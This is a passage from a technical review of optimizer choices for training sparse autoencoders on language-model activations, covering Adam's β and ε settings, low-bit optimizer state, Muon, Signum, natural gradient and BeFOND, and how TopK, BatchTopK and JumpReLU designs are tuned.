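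| 1 million | 244 steps | 14.7α | 8.1 steps | 2.8α |
| 10 million | 2,440 steps | 30α | 77 steps | 8.6α |

At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and with 768 numbers per activation vector, moving every weight by 14.7α shifts a unit-length direction by 12% of its length. A handful of firings can therefore greatly change the direction of a rare latent, even at a learning rate that looks cautious for the rest of the dictionary. Real firings are also unevenly spaced. After 1,000 steps without a firing, the next one in this example would move the weights by about 19α.

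With batches of 131,072, the same latent gets a gradient in about one batch in eight, and each of these gradients moves its weights by 2.8α in total. If β₁ = 0.9, Adam is still applying one gradient when the next arrives, so the weights move fairly smoothly and no single step exceeds about 0.5α.

At the same learning rate, the larger batch moves this latent about a fifth as far per million tokens. A common latent whose gradients all point the same way slows down by a factor of 32, because it moves by about α per step and there are 1/32 as many steps. Multiplying the learning rate by 5.7, following the square-root rule for batch size, would restore the rare latent's speed but leave the common one slower than with the smaller batch.

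Raising β₂ makes the jumps of very rare latents larger. At the smaller batch size, the latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would move by 46α per firing with β₂ = 0.9999, but only 10α with β₂ = 0.99. But Kingma and Ba recommend a β₂ close to 1 for sparse gradients, because averaging over few steps gives a poor estimate of their size. No published SAE sweep shows whether noisier estimates or larger jumps are worse.

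### Whether β₁ should be 0

Anthropic's February 2024 list of improvements to SAE training included a change to β₁. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the change set β₁ to 0 and led to fewer dead latents in larger autoencoders. In March 2024, Anthropic withdrew several of its earlier recommendations because they no longer gave a meaningful improvement after bug fixes and other changes had lowered its training losses. Its later recipes set β₁ to 0.9.

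Google DeepMind tested β₁ = 0 on three sites in GELU-2L, a small language model. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan reports that this setting typically recovered more of the language model's loss at a given L0 and never did worse, so the team made it the default.

The post gives the alternative as 0.99 and calls it the default, but Adam's usual β1 is 0.9. If 0.99 isn't a slip, the post compared against much longer-lasting momentum. The push left over after a run of gradients would be worth about 99 full steps instead of nine, and an improvement over that setting would be weak evidence of an improvement over 0.9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did compare with 0.9 for JumpReLU, and found lower values only slightly better.

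The effect also depends on other settings. In the same Google DeepMind post, removing the offset that the encoder subtracts from its input made results slightly worse at 0.99 but little different at 0. An SAE can represent the same functions with or without the offset, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning either β. Their large batches, auxiliary loss and averaged weights probably all make momentum matter less.

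One untested explanation fits all of these results. For an isolated firing, β₁ changes only the timing of the update. Momentum matters more for latents that fire every few batches. If several gradients in a row push such a latent down until it stops firing, training with β₁ = 0 leaves it just below the firing threshold, while leftover momentum at β₁ = 0.9 pushes it well below. Setting β₁ to 0 would then keep more latents alive in a setup where many die, but do little in one where other methods already keep them alive. This would account for Anthropic's March note if the bug fixes had moved its setup from the first kind to the second.

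One reason to prefer 0.9 is that a rare latent then spreads its 14.7α over tens of steps, which gives the latents that fire alongside it time to adjust. The measured differences are too small to justify including β₁ in a first sweep. β₁ = 0 is worth trying if many latents die early in training and a lower learning rate doesn't help.

### When ε slows down rare latents

When large batches shrink the averaged gradients towards ε, latents that fire rarely slow down first because they have the smallest $v$. Gao and colleagues guard against this by setting ε to 6.25×10⁻¹⁰, a sixteenth of the usual value.

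As a rough example, suppose inputs have length one and 768 coordinates, the SAE leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, and a latent fires with strength 0.2. One firing then contributes about 0.006 to the gradient of a typical decoder weight, before dividing by batch size. The table shows the size of Adam's step as a share of its size with ε = 0.

| Latent fires on one token in | Batch 4,096, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Batch 131,072, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Batch 131,072, ε = 6.25×10⁻¹⁰ |
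|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 million | 91% | 62% | 96% |
| 10 million | 83% | 35% | 89% |

At the larger batch size, the usual ε effectively lowers the learning rate for rare latents only. This would barely change the total loss. The last column shows little left to gain from an even smaller ε, which fits the low sensitivity that Gao and colleagues report.

Google DeepMind's ε of 10⁻⁸ is less of a problem at its batch size of 4,096. Anyone who uses that recipe with a larger batch should lower ε in proportion. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant has the same effect as dividing ε by that constant, but any limit on gradient norm must then be multiplied by the constant too.

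A small ε also makes the weight of an auxiliary loss matter less. A dead latent's only gradient comes from that loss, and as long as ε is negligible, Adam scales the gradient up to ordinary step sizes whether the weight is 1/32 or 1/8. This probably helps explain why Gao and colleagues, who typically use 1/32, found that training was not very sensitive to the weight.

### Removing the part of the gradient that only changes length

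Many recipes hold every decoder direction $d_i$ at length one by rescaling it after each step. Any part of the gradient that points along $d_i$ is then wasted, since it changes only the length. Bricken and colleagues first did nothing about this, and then found that removing the parallel part before Adam processes the gradient gave a small but real reduction in total loss:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - (g_i\cdot d_i)\,d_i .$$

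They attribute the gain to removing a mismatch between the gradient that Adam uses and the true gradient under the length constraint. With an L1 penalty, the mismatch persists during training because shrinkage leaves the reconstruction too short along $d_i$, which a longer decoder direction would correct. Once the encoder has settled, the average gradient along $d_i$ has size λ times the latent's average activation and always pushes towards a longer $d_i$.

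Rescaling after the step does not fully undo this, because Adam divides each coordinate by its own $\sqrt{v}$. If the gradient always points exactly along $d_i$, Adam's step has about the same size in every coordinate. For a random $d_i$, the part of the step perpendicular to $d_i$ is about 60% of the step's length, so the latent rotates even though the gradient has no perpendicular part. The parallel part of the gradient also inflates $v$, which shortens the useful steps.

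Even after projection, Adam's division tilts the step slightly, so it isn't exactly perpendicular to $d_i$ and the code has to rescale the directions as well. Gao and colleagues use both projection and rescaling. Their TopK design has no L1 penalty, so there is no constant pull towards longer directions and projection probably helps less.

Recipes that leave the lengths free, such as the one Anthropic published in April 2024, need neither operation. Leftover projection code would harm such a recipe because it would remove the gradient needed to adjust the lengths.

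### Clearing the averages of a revived latent

When Bricken and colleagues reset a dead latent, they also reset Adam's averages for every weight and bias they change. The old averages come from gradients for the latent's previous direction, and if those gradients were large, $v$ (the average of squared gradients) makes the new steps too small.

Clearing Adam's stored averages matters less the longer a latent has been silent. Bricken and colleagues reset latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. By then, with β₂ = 0.999, less than a hundred-thousandth of the old $v$ remains and the average gradient has vanished, so clearing both changes almost nothing.

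After a shorter wait of 1,000 steps without firing, 37% of $v$ is left. If the latent used to have a gradient at every step and its new gradients are a tenth as large, its first updates with β₁ = 0 are only about 0.16α, and the old gradients still make up most of $v$ for another 3,600 steps. Small new gradients are likely because the reset gives the encoder direction only a fifth of its usual length, so that the latent fires weakly at first.

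Clearing the averages makes the first few steps too large instead, and the renewed warmup after resets protects against this. The code should clear only the entries for the revived latents, since clearing the whole optimizer state would make the first steps too large for every live latent as well.

### Storing the averages in fewer bits

Adam's two averages take twice as much memory as the weights at the same precision. For a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B, they take 36 GiB in the usual 32-bit format, and full-precision training does not fit on an 80 GB GPU. In a Goodfire study, chanind-goodfire tested how far the averages can be shrunk.

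The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 100, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The most revealing test again measured error on rare, large inputs excluded from training. Here, those inputs were the first token of each sequence, whose activation vectors are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones. Every run in the table stored the weights themselves in 16 bits.

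| How Adam's averages were stored | Seeds | Error on sequence-start tokens, relative to full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1 | 0.99× |
| 16-bit | 1 | 1.22× |
| 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 3 | 2.10× |
| 8-bit integer | 3 | 23.5× |
| 4-bit integer | 3 | 24.4× |
| 8-bit floating point | 3 | 65.7× |

Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. It removes most of the damage while using the same 256 levels as plain 8-bit storage, so the number of levels is not the main problem. Ordinary rounding probably causes the damage by discarding the same small changes at every step, so the errors accumulate.

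Unfamiliar inputs alone don't cause the failure. On another excluded class, with activations smaller than usual, all eleven storage schemes in the study gave errors between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. On Qwen2.5-3B, plain 8-bit averages made the error on sequence-start tokens 5.6 times as large. This was a smaller increase than on Gemma, even though those tokens' activations are 55 times the ordinary length. Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma did worse, at 43 times the error, and stochastic rounding removed 99% of the excess.

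In the main comparison, the problem did not show up in the sparse-probing benchmark. Plain 8-bit averages lowered the score on Gemma by 0.0027, less than the spread between seeds. But reconstruction of ordinary tokens got measurably worse, with explained variance falling from 0.815 to 0.806. This is about 5% more error, far above the variation between repeated runs.

The 16-bit result is the most useful in practice, but it is also one of the weakest because a single run can't show whether 22% is a real degradation or ordinary variation. The result also doesn't rule out harm to rare latents. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. At β₂ = 0.999, $v$ should shrink by 0.1% on each step when the latent doesn't fire, but if the code rounds to the nearest value, $v$ stays the same.

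In the example of one firing in a million tokens, $v$ would then climb over a few hundred firings from 0.0046 $g^2$ to somewhere between a quarter and a half of $g^2$. Each firing would move the weights by only 1.4 to 2 learning rates instead of 14.7. None of the study's tests measures rare latents separately, so such a slowdown could have gone unnoticed. Stochastic rounding would prevent the slowdown at 16 bits as well.

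JumpReLU has a further weakness, in its thresholds. Of the three runs that ended with L0 at 17, 70 and 86, the first used full-precision averages, the second 8-bit averages, and the third 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding. (The target was 100, so the full-precision run missed it by the most, and its coefficient was evidently too strong.)

The likely cause is that rounding nearly stops the thresholds from moving. In a shorter experiment, each step moved them one-thirteenth as far with 8-bit averages as with full precision. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone lowered L0 from 331 to 27, close to the 20 reached with full precision throughout. The evidence for this explanation comes from one seed and a reduced training budget. Storing both averages in full precision takes only 8 MiB for a million thresholds.

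Chanind-goodfire recommends 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding, with the thresholds' averages in full precision. Stochastic rounding takes no extra memory and adds about 1.6% to the time per step. At a million latents, 16-bit averages also fit on the GPU, with peak memory of 54 GiB compared with 46 GiB for 8-bit. They look like the safer choice unless the extra memory would keep a run from fitting, preferably with stochastic rounding. 4-bit averages make no sense with the library used in the study, because it expands them to 32 bits during each update, which raises peak memory to 77 GiB.

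Setting β₁ to 0 would save memory without any rounding. The average gradient then equals the current gradient, so it need not be stored, and a 32-bit $v$ alone takes 18 GiB, the same as two 16-bit averages. This saves memory only if the training code skips the unused average. The study did not include this option.

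## Muon, Signum and natural gradient in place of Adam

Adam narrows the gap between rare and common latents but doesn't close it. Researchers have reported large gains from three other update rules, such as cutting training time in half or needing only a hundredth of the updates. None of these reports compares the new rule with a well-tuned Adam on a wide, ordinary SAE.

### Signum

Signum keeps a running average of the gradient, as Adam does, but uses only its sign:

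$$m_t=\beta\, m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t).$$

Every weight whose average isn't exactly zero moves by α at every step. There is no average of squared gradients and no ε.

Under Signum with β = 0.95, a rare latent's average gradient shrinks by 5% per step after the latent fires but keeps its sign, so each of the latent's weights moves by α per step in the same direction until the next firing. If the latent fires in one batch out of 244, each weight moves by 244α per firing, compared with 14.7α under Adam.

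Sign-based rules need lower learning rates, which offsets part of this. For Lion, a close relative of Signum, the Kempner Institute's *Compare optimizers* recommends a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's (Adam with a separate weight decay). At a tenth of Adam's rate, this latent would still move 1.7 times as far per firing as under Adam. A latent that fires a tenth as often could move each weight by more than its typical size in response to a single token.

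The same persistence might revive dead latents, though this explanation is untested. A dead latent stops moving under Adam once the leftover momentum fades, but under Signum it drifts at full speed for more than a thousand steps, until the stored average is too small for the number format to represent. On centred data, a drifting encoder direction has a good chance of matching some inputs again.

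### Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A singular value decomposition writes the averaged gradient as $M = USV^\top$, a sum of perpendicular patterns whose strengths are on the diagonal of $S$. In the version that *Musec* (2026) sets out, Muon replaces every nonzero strength with 1:

$$W \leftarrow W-\alpha\, UV^\top .$$

The full decomposition is too slow to compute at every step, so implementations approximate it with Newton–Schulz iterations. They scale $M$ down to a starting matrix $X$ and repeat

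$$X \leftarrow aX+b\,(XX^\top)X+c\,(XX^\top)^2X,$$

usually five times. The Kempner Institute uses the standard constants $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, which push the singular values towards 1.

The encoder has one row per latent, and its Muon step can also be written as

$$UV^\top = M\,(M^\top M)^{-1/2}.$$

The second factor is the same for every latent. Muon therefore equalizes step sizes across directions of activation space but not across latents. If two latents have averaged gradients in the same direction and one gradient is a hundred times smaller, that latent's step is a hundred times smaller too. A rare latent gets larger steps only if its gradients point in directions that few other latents use.

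*Aurora* (2026) describes a related failure in other networks. Under Muon, some neurons received about an equal share of each update, while the rest received almost none and were dead. U-NorMuon, a variant that also equalizes the rows, left no dead neurons in any setting tested and reached a lower validation loss. An SAE encoder could be especially vulnerable to this failure because it has far more rows than columns and many rare latents.

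Muon does offer one protection against deaths that Adam lacks. Since the step has no singular value much above 1, the changes in all pre-activations on an input $x$ satisfy, approximately,

$$\lVert \Delta a\rVert_2 \le \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert_2 .$$

With 32,768 latents and inputs of length √768, the root-mean-square shift per latent is at most 0.15α. A large offset shared by all inputs therefore can't push the whole dictionary far down in one step, as it can under Adam. (Some implementations multiply the step by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, which changes this figure.)

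By the same bound, the typical shift falls as 1/√n at a constant α, the same power as in OpenAI's learning-rate rule. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) expect the learning rate to carry over to larger models without retuning. That would be useful for wide dictionaries, but no published SAE sweep has tested it.

### Natural gradient

Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by how far the weights move. Natural gradient measures it by how much the model's probability distribution changes, which the Fisher information matrix $F$ captures:

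$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}.$$

To apply this to an SAE's decoder, one treats each input as the reconstruction plus Gaussian noise. The Fisher matrix then reduces to the average products of latent activations, and the update becomes

$$W_{\text{dec}} \leftarrow W_{\text{dec}}-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}.$$

If no two latents ever fired together, the natural gradient update would divide each latent's gradient by its average squared activation. A latent that fires a thousandth as often has an average gradient and a divisor that are both a thousand times smaller, so how often it fires cancels out. The matrix's off-diagonal entries correct for latents that fire together. The damping constant ε has to stay small because, as it grows, it weakens the correction for the rarest latents first.

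In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version of this cancellation when the latent activations are held fixed. Under natural gradient, all decoder errors shrink at the same rate. Under plain gradient descent, the slowest error takes longer to shrink than the fastest by a factor of at least the ratio between the highest and lowest latent firing rates. A similar calculation for Adam gives a factor of at least the square root of that ratio. If firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%, the factor is at least 800 for plain gradient descent and 28 for Adam.

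The proof requires every latent to be somewhat active in the batch. This holds in Vafaii and colleagues' model, where each latent's probability of being on never reaches zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is inactive throughout a batch gets zero decoder gradient, and dividing that gradient by a small number still gives zero.

The table compares the rules for an ordinary SAE latent that fires in one batch out of $P$. The comparison assumes that other latents' gradients stay about the same and that natural gradient uses only the current batch.

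| Rule | Movement per firing | Average movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | grows roughly as √P, up to about 32α | falls roughly as 1/√P at first, then as 1/P |
| Signum | Pα | α, regardless of P |
| Muon | about the same for any P | falls as 1/P |
| Natural gradient | about the same for any P | falls as 1/P |

### Reports of faster training with Muon and Signum

An EleutherAI researcher said the team fixed dead latents by using Muon or Signum, or by lowering $k$ linearly during training, and that the two optimizers also cut training time by about 50%. The comment includes no learning rates, widths or counts of dead latents, and it is unclear whether the saving was in steps or hours. The evidence comes from people who train many SAEs, but it doesn't show that Adam was run at its best learning rate or that the finished dictionaries were better.

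The learning rate still matters with Muon. In a follow-up experiment on a small language model, the researcher stacked several TopK layers and trained them with Muon. The number of dead latents grew as layers were added, but slightly lowering the learning rate reduced the share of dead latents to around 3% with no loss in performance.

The largest reported speedup is from Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), who found in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that Muon sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam. They used 8,192 latents on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a constant learning rate and a momentum of 0.95. Each latent activation is a quadratic function of the input, $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, and no threshold sets it to zero. Almost every latent therefore gets a gradient on every token, so the result is little evidence about latents that rarely fire. The fivefold figure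 is also the best case, and the size of any speedup depends on how well Adam was tuned.

*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits for 590 steps. Muon lowered the loss fastest at first, but Adam later overtook it in test accuracy. Switching from Muon to Adam after 40 steps gave a lower training loss than using Adam throughout. The same switch might work for SAEs, which also have two layers, but this is weak evidence because the network was so small and had no rare latents.

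The optimizer can also change which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a pixel pattern to images of digits as a second cue. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel pattern, while the one trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit. Similarly, an SAE trained with Muon might learn a noticeably different dictionary from one trained with Adam, even if their reconstruction errors match.

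Results for Signum on language models are hard to apply to SAEs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Signum with a large weight decay did better than AdamW at the same learning rate, but the comparison didn't use each optimizer's best rate. Large weight decay also lost its general advantage in the longest runs, and Anthropic's SAE recipe doesn't use it.

### Natural gradient on a TopK SAE

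Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran the cleanest test of natural gradient on a standard design, changing only the decoder update of a TopK SAE. In one configuration with a 410-million-parameter model, Picozzi planted known features and matched them one-to-one with the decoder directions. Natural gradient raised the average cosine similarity between the matched pairs from 0.167 to 0.480, and it improved in all three seeds.

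The baseline score is suspiciously low. Models of this size usually have activation vectors of about 1,024 numbers, and among several thousand random directions of that size, the best match to a planted feature would have a similarity of 0.11 to 0.13. The ordinary SAE had apparently learned very little about the planted features, so better tuning or longer training might have closed much of the gap.

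### BeFOND and its hundredfold saving in updates

BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues, has no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly revises the probability that each latent is on, and latents that explain the same part of the input suppress one another. It uses natural gradient both for these revisions and for learning the dictionary, so comparing it with an ordinary SAE does not isolate the effect of the optimizer.

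Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 latents for 16,384 known features. After 1,000 updates, it had an MCC (the average similarity between learned and true directions) of 0.500. Two versions that learned the dictionary with ordinary gradients were still worse after 100,000 updates, both on MCC and at detecting the rarest quarter of features. They tuned each version separately, with a peak learning rate of 0.006 for BeFOND and 0.1 for the other two.

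Neither of the slower versions used Adam for the dictionary. Plain gradient descent should be at least 800 times slower on the rarest features than on the most common ones, so a hundredfold speedup is unsurprising and doesn't carry over to comparisons with Adam.

The model closest to BeFOND that uses Adam also infers its latents iteratively, but learns the dictionary with Adam. It reached an MCC of 0.784 after about 195,000 updates, with 570 dead latents on average. BeFOND reached 0.898 after about 89,000 updates, with almost no dead latents. This suggests that BeFOND improves final quality as well as speed, though the two models also differed in inference method and batch size.

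Ordinary SAEs trained with Adam came much closer after Vafaii and colleagues improved the training recipes. The changes included resampling or a rule that keeps every latent firing, learning-rate decay, and a new target L0. The figures below are for one seed.

| Design | MCC, original recipe | MCC, improved recipe | F1 on rarest quarter, improved recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.535 | 0.812 | 0.585 |
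| JumpReLU | 0.484 | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.590 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| BeFOND | 0.899 | – | 0.955 (original) |

The improved recipes closed 76% to 91% of the MCC gap while keeping Adam and its learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴. Most of BeFOND's original MCC lead therefore didn't depend on replacing Adam. The remaining gap is larger for rare features, as the theory predicts, but a learning-rate sweep for the baselines might have narrowed it further.

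Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They used single-latent probing and RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity without altering its others.

| Method | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK, Adam | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
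| Iterative inference, Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU, Adam | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after 6 million tokens, more than 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. But BatchTopK with Adam also came within 0.001 of that accuracy with 160 times fewer tokens than Gemma Scope. Much of the reduction is therefore probably due to the benchmark, or to rescaling the inputs to equal variance in every direction, which both BeFOND and BatchTopK did. With five latents per probe, BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK shrank to 0.003 (0.817 against 0.814).

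The RAVEL result is more convincing, because BeFOND also beat dictionaries trained for far longer. But the tuning was unequal, since BatchTopK used a constant learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ at every width, while BeFOND's rate decayed and several of its other settings changed with width. If 3×10⁻⁴ is too high for 524,288 latents, as OpenAI's rule implies, some of BeFOND's growing lead at large widths could come from BatchTopK's learning rate.

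### Memory and computation

Saving memory alone is a poor reason to switch from Adam to Signum or Muon. Adam stores two numbers per weight, and Signum stores one. Muon also needs about one, according to the documentation of nanochat, a language-model training project whose variant adds a small extra term. Setting Adam's β₁ to 0 can save as much memory as switching, and storing both of Adam's averages in 8 bits saves more.

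Removing one of Adam's two moving averages would also save only a small part of the total memory at moderate widths. At 262,144 latents, chanind-goodfire measured peak memory use of 49.6 GiB with full-precision Adam, and removing one average would save 4.5 GiB.

Signum adds almost no computation, but Muon can add a lot when batches are small. Five Newton–Schulz iterations on the encoder and decoder take about $40nd^2$ operations, while a dense SAE training step takes about $10Bnd$ for a batch of $B$ tokens. The overhead is therefore roughly

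$$\frac{40\,nd^2}{10\,Bnd}=\frac{4d}{B},$$

whatever the width. For Gemma 2 2B, with $d = 2{,}304$, Muon would more than triple the work per step at a batch size of 4,096 but add only 7% at 131,072. At the smaller size, halving the number of steps would not save any time unless the hardware ran these multiplications much faster than the rest of the step.

Natural gradient looks impossible at large widths, because $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ has $n^2$ entries, or about 275 billion for 524,288 latents. Picozzi avoids building it. If the rows of $A$ hold the latent activations for the $B$ tokens in a batch, the Woodbury identity gives

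$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{B}A^\top A+\varepsilon I\Big)^{-1}=\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[I-A^\top\big(\varepsilon B I+AA^\top\big)^{-1}A\Big],$$

which requires inverting only a $B \times B$ matrix.

BeFOND's full procedure is much slower than an ordinary SAE. With 524,288 latents, it took 989 seconds per million tokens on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 70 for BatchTopK. In the time BeFOND needs for 50 million tokens, BatchTopK could train on about 700 million. Iterative inference with Adam took only 78 seconds, which suggests that BeFOND's dictionary update and other extra computations account for much of the extra time, though the two methods ran on different software.

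### Settings that replace Adam's

Signum needs a learning rate and a momentum coefficient β. Natural gradient needs a learning rate and ε for the decoder, and the SAE's encoder still needs a separate optimizer. For Muon, Jordan and colleagues say that a momentum of 0.95 and five Newton–Schulz iterations usually work, which leaves the learning rate and weight decay to tune. Their example uses a learning rate of 0.02 for Muon and 3×10⁻⁴ for AdamW, so a good rate for Adam doesn't indicate a good rate for Muon.

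Muon is recommended only for hidden layers, with AdamW for embeddings, output layers and biases. An SAE has only an input and an output matrix, so using Muon on either goes beyond that advice. The biases and JumpReLU thresholds should stay on Adam with their own learning rate. In the Kempner Institute's software, these parameters use Muon's learning rate unless the user sets another. At the software's example rate of 0.003, one step could move a threshold all the way across the 0.001-wide window that Google DeepMind uses to estimate threshold gradients.

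A learning rate copied from sparsify may have been meant for Signum or Muon rather than Adam. EleutherAI's documentation for version 1.3.0 gives the inverse-square-root rule for the default rate but doesn't name the default optimizer. Checking which optimizer the rate was for, and setting both explicitly, avoids a mismatch. `python -m sparsify --help` lists the training options.

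## Whether TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated designs need less tuning

Some SAE designs are said to be easier to tune than the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty. "Easier to tune" could mean that a design has fewer settings, that a wider range of values works for each setting, or that values tuned on one language model also work on another. A design can have one of these advantages without the others, and researchers seldom specify which one they mean.

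### Settings by design

Every design needs a width and the usual optimizer settings. The table lists what else someone has to choose.

| Design | To control sparsity | To keep latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ | length of the λ warmup, or a resampling schedule |
| Gated | λ | a resampling schedule in the original version |
| TopK and BatchTopK | k | weight of the auxiliary loss, number of dead latents it trains, time without firing before a latent counts as dead |
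| JumpReLU (Google DeepMind) | λ, starting threshold, bandwidth | no dedicated setting |
| JumpReLU (Anthropic) | λ, length of its warmup, starting threshold, bandwidth, steepness of the penalty | weight of a loss on silent latents, share of latents firing at the start |

By this count, TopK has more settings than the L1 design it was meant to simplify, but most of them need little tuning. Gao and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to the auxiliary loss's weight or to the number of dead latents used in that loss, which they set close to half the input dimension. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation.

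The constraint on the length of the decoder directions is also optional in TopK, because TopK has no L1 penalty that longer directions could weaken. Holding the directions at length one lowers its error only slightly.

Gated SAEs can have the fewest settings to tune. Rajamanoharan and colleagues no longer needed resampling once they weighted each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which left only λ to tune. But their gated SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations consistently worse than JumpReLU SAEs at the same sparsity.

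### Choosing k instead of λ

Gao and colleagues say that TopK simplifies tuning because k sets L0 directly. A learning-rate sweep therefore needs only one run per rate instead of several with different values of λ.

TopK still requires choosing k. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes TopK as "effectively substituting one form of hyperparameter for another". In Gao and colleagues' tests, a larger k made latents better at detecting known concepts but harder to explain with simple text patterns, so the best k depends on what the SAE is for.

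A TopK SAE also depends on the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues let more latents fire after training, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k active latents and weighted by 1/8, fixed this but slightly increased the error at k.

ReLU SAEs are more flexible because a single training run can cover several values of L0. Training one with a weak sparsity penalty and then keeping only its largest activations sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. Reusing a run in this way offsets some of the extra runs needed to find λ.

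### What happens when k is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

Their simplest test uses five known features, with an average of two active at a time. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and it moved away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each absorbed part of it. When that feature tended to be absent while the others were present, they absorbed a negative part of it.

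The reconstruction error rewards this mixing. Suppose that two features with perpendicular directions are present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ may fire. If its direction is correct, the squared error is $m_j^2$. Tilting the direction by a small amount $\delta$ towards feature $j$ changes the error to

$$\frac{(m_j-\delta m_i)^2}{1+\delta^2}\;\approx\; m_j^2-2\,\delta\, m_i m_j .$$

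When feature $i$ is present alone, the tilt adds only about $\delta^2 m_i^2$ to the error. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

This proof leaves out the learned offsets, so it predicts that even unrelated features will mix, which they did not do in the experiments. The decoder offset probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average of whatever the latents miss, leaving only correlations to exploit.

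A larger test used 50 features, of which about 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. At that L0, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features. If k is too low, a learning-rate sweep that ranks runs by reconstruction error could therefore select the dictionary with more mixing.

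Starting with k too high is safer than starting with it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so they looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents absorb the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. Most public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

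There is fairly strong evidence that very low values of k do harm, but 200 is not a precise target. On one layer of Gemma, the average similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

### Whether a penalty finds the right L0

A design with a penalty can settle near the right L0 without the user specifying it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Anthropic's version of JumpReLU on the 50-feature data, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. On such data, λ needs less precise tuning than k, since every change in k changes L0.

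The same plateau was not shown on a language model. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better on sparse probing at high L0. The suspected reason is that each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents, which can be too high for some and too low for others.

A plateau makes it hard to reach a particular L0. L0 can also drift for unrelated reasons, such as storing Adam's averages in 8 bits.

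### Two versions of JumpReLU

Google DeepMind's version of JumpReLU has fewer settings than Anthropic's, but Chanin found it much harder to train. L0 barely fell for most of a run, and raising λ seemed to have no effect until after about a billion tokens. He also never got it to work in a toy model. With Anthropic's version, changing λ changed L0, and training needed far fewer tokens. This is one person's account, and it includes no training curves from the slow runs.

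The slow response could come from the way Adam treats the thresholds. In Google DeepMind's version, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, while all other parameters learn purely to reconstruct the input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the gradient for the threshold $\theta_i$ is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot r \;\big|\; a_i=\theta_i\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i),$$

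where $r$ is the part of the input that the reconstruction missed and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. While the threshold is low, the first term is small and λ dominates. Doubling λ then doubles the gradient, and Adam cancels the doubling, so the threshold rises at the same speed. λ matters only once the threshold is high enough for the reconstruction term to oppose it. This fits Chanin's description, but nobody has tested it.

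Anthropic changed several things at once. It replaced the count of active latents with the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\big(4\,z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\big).$$

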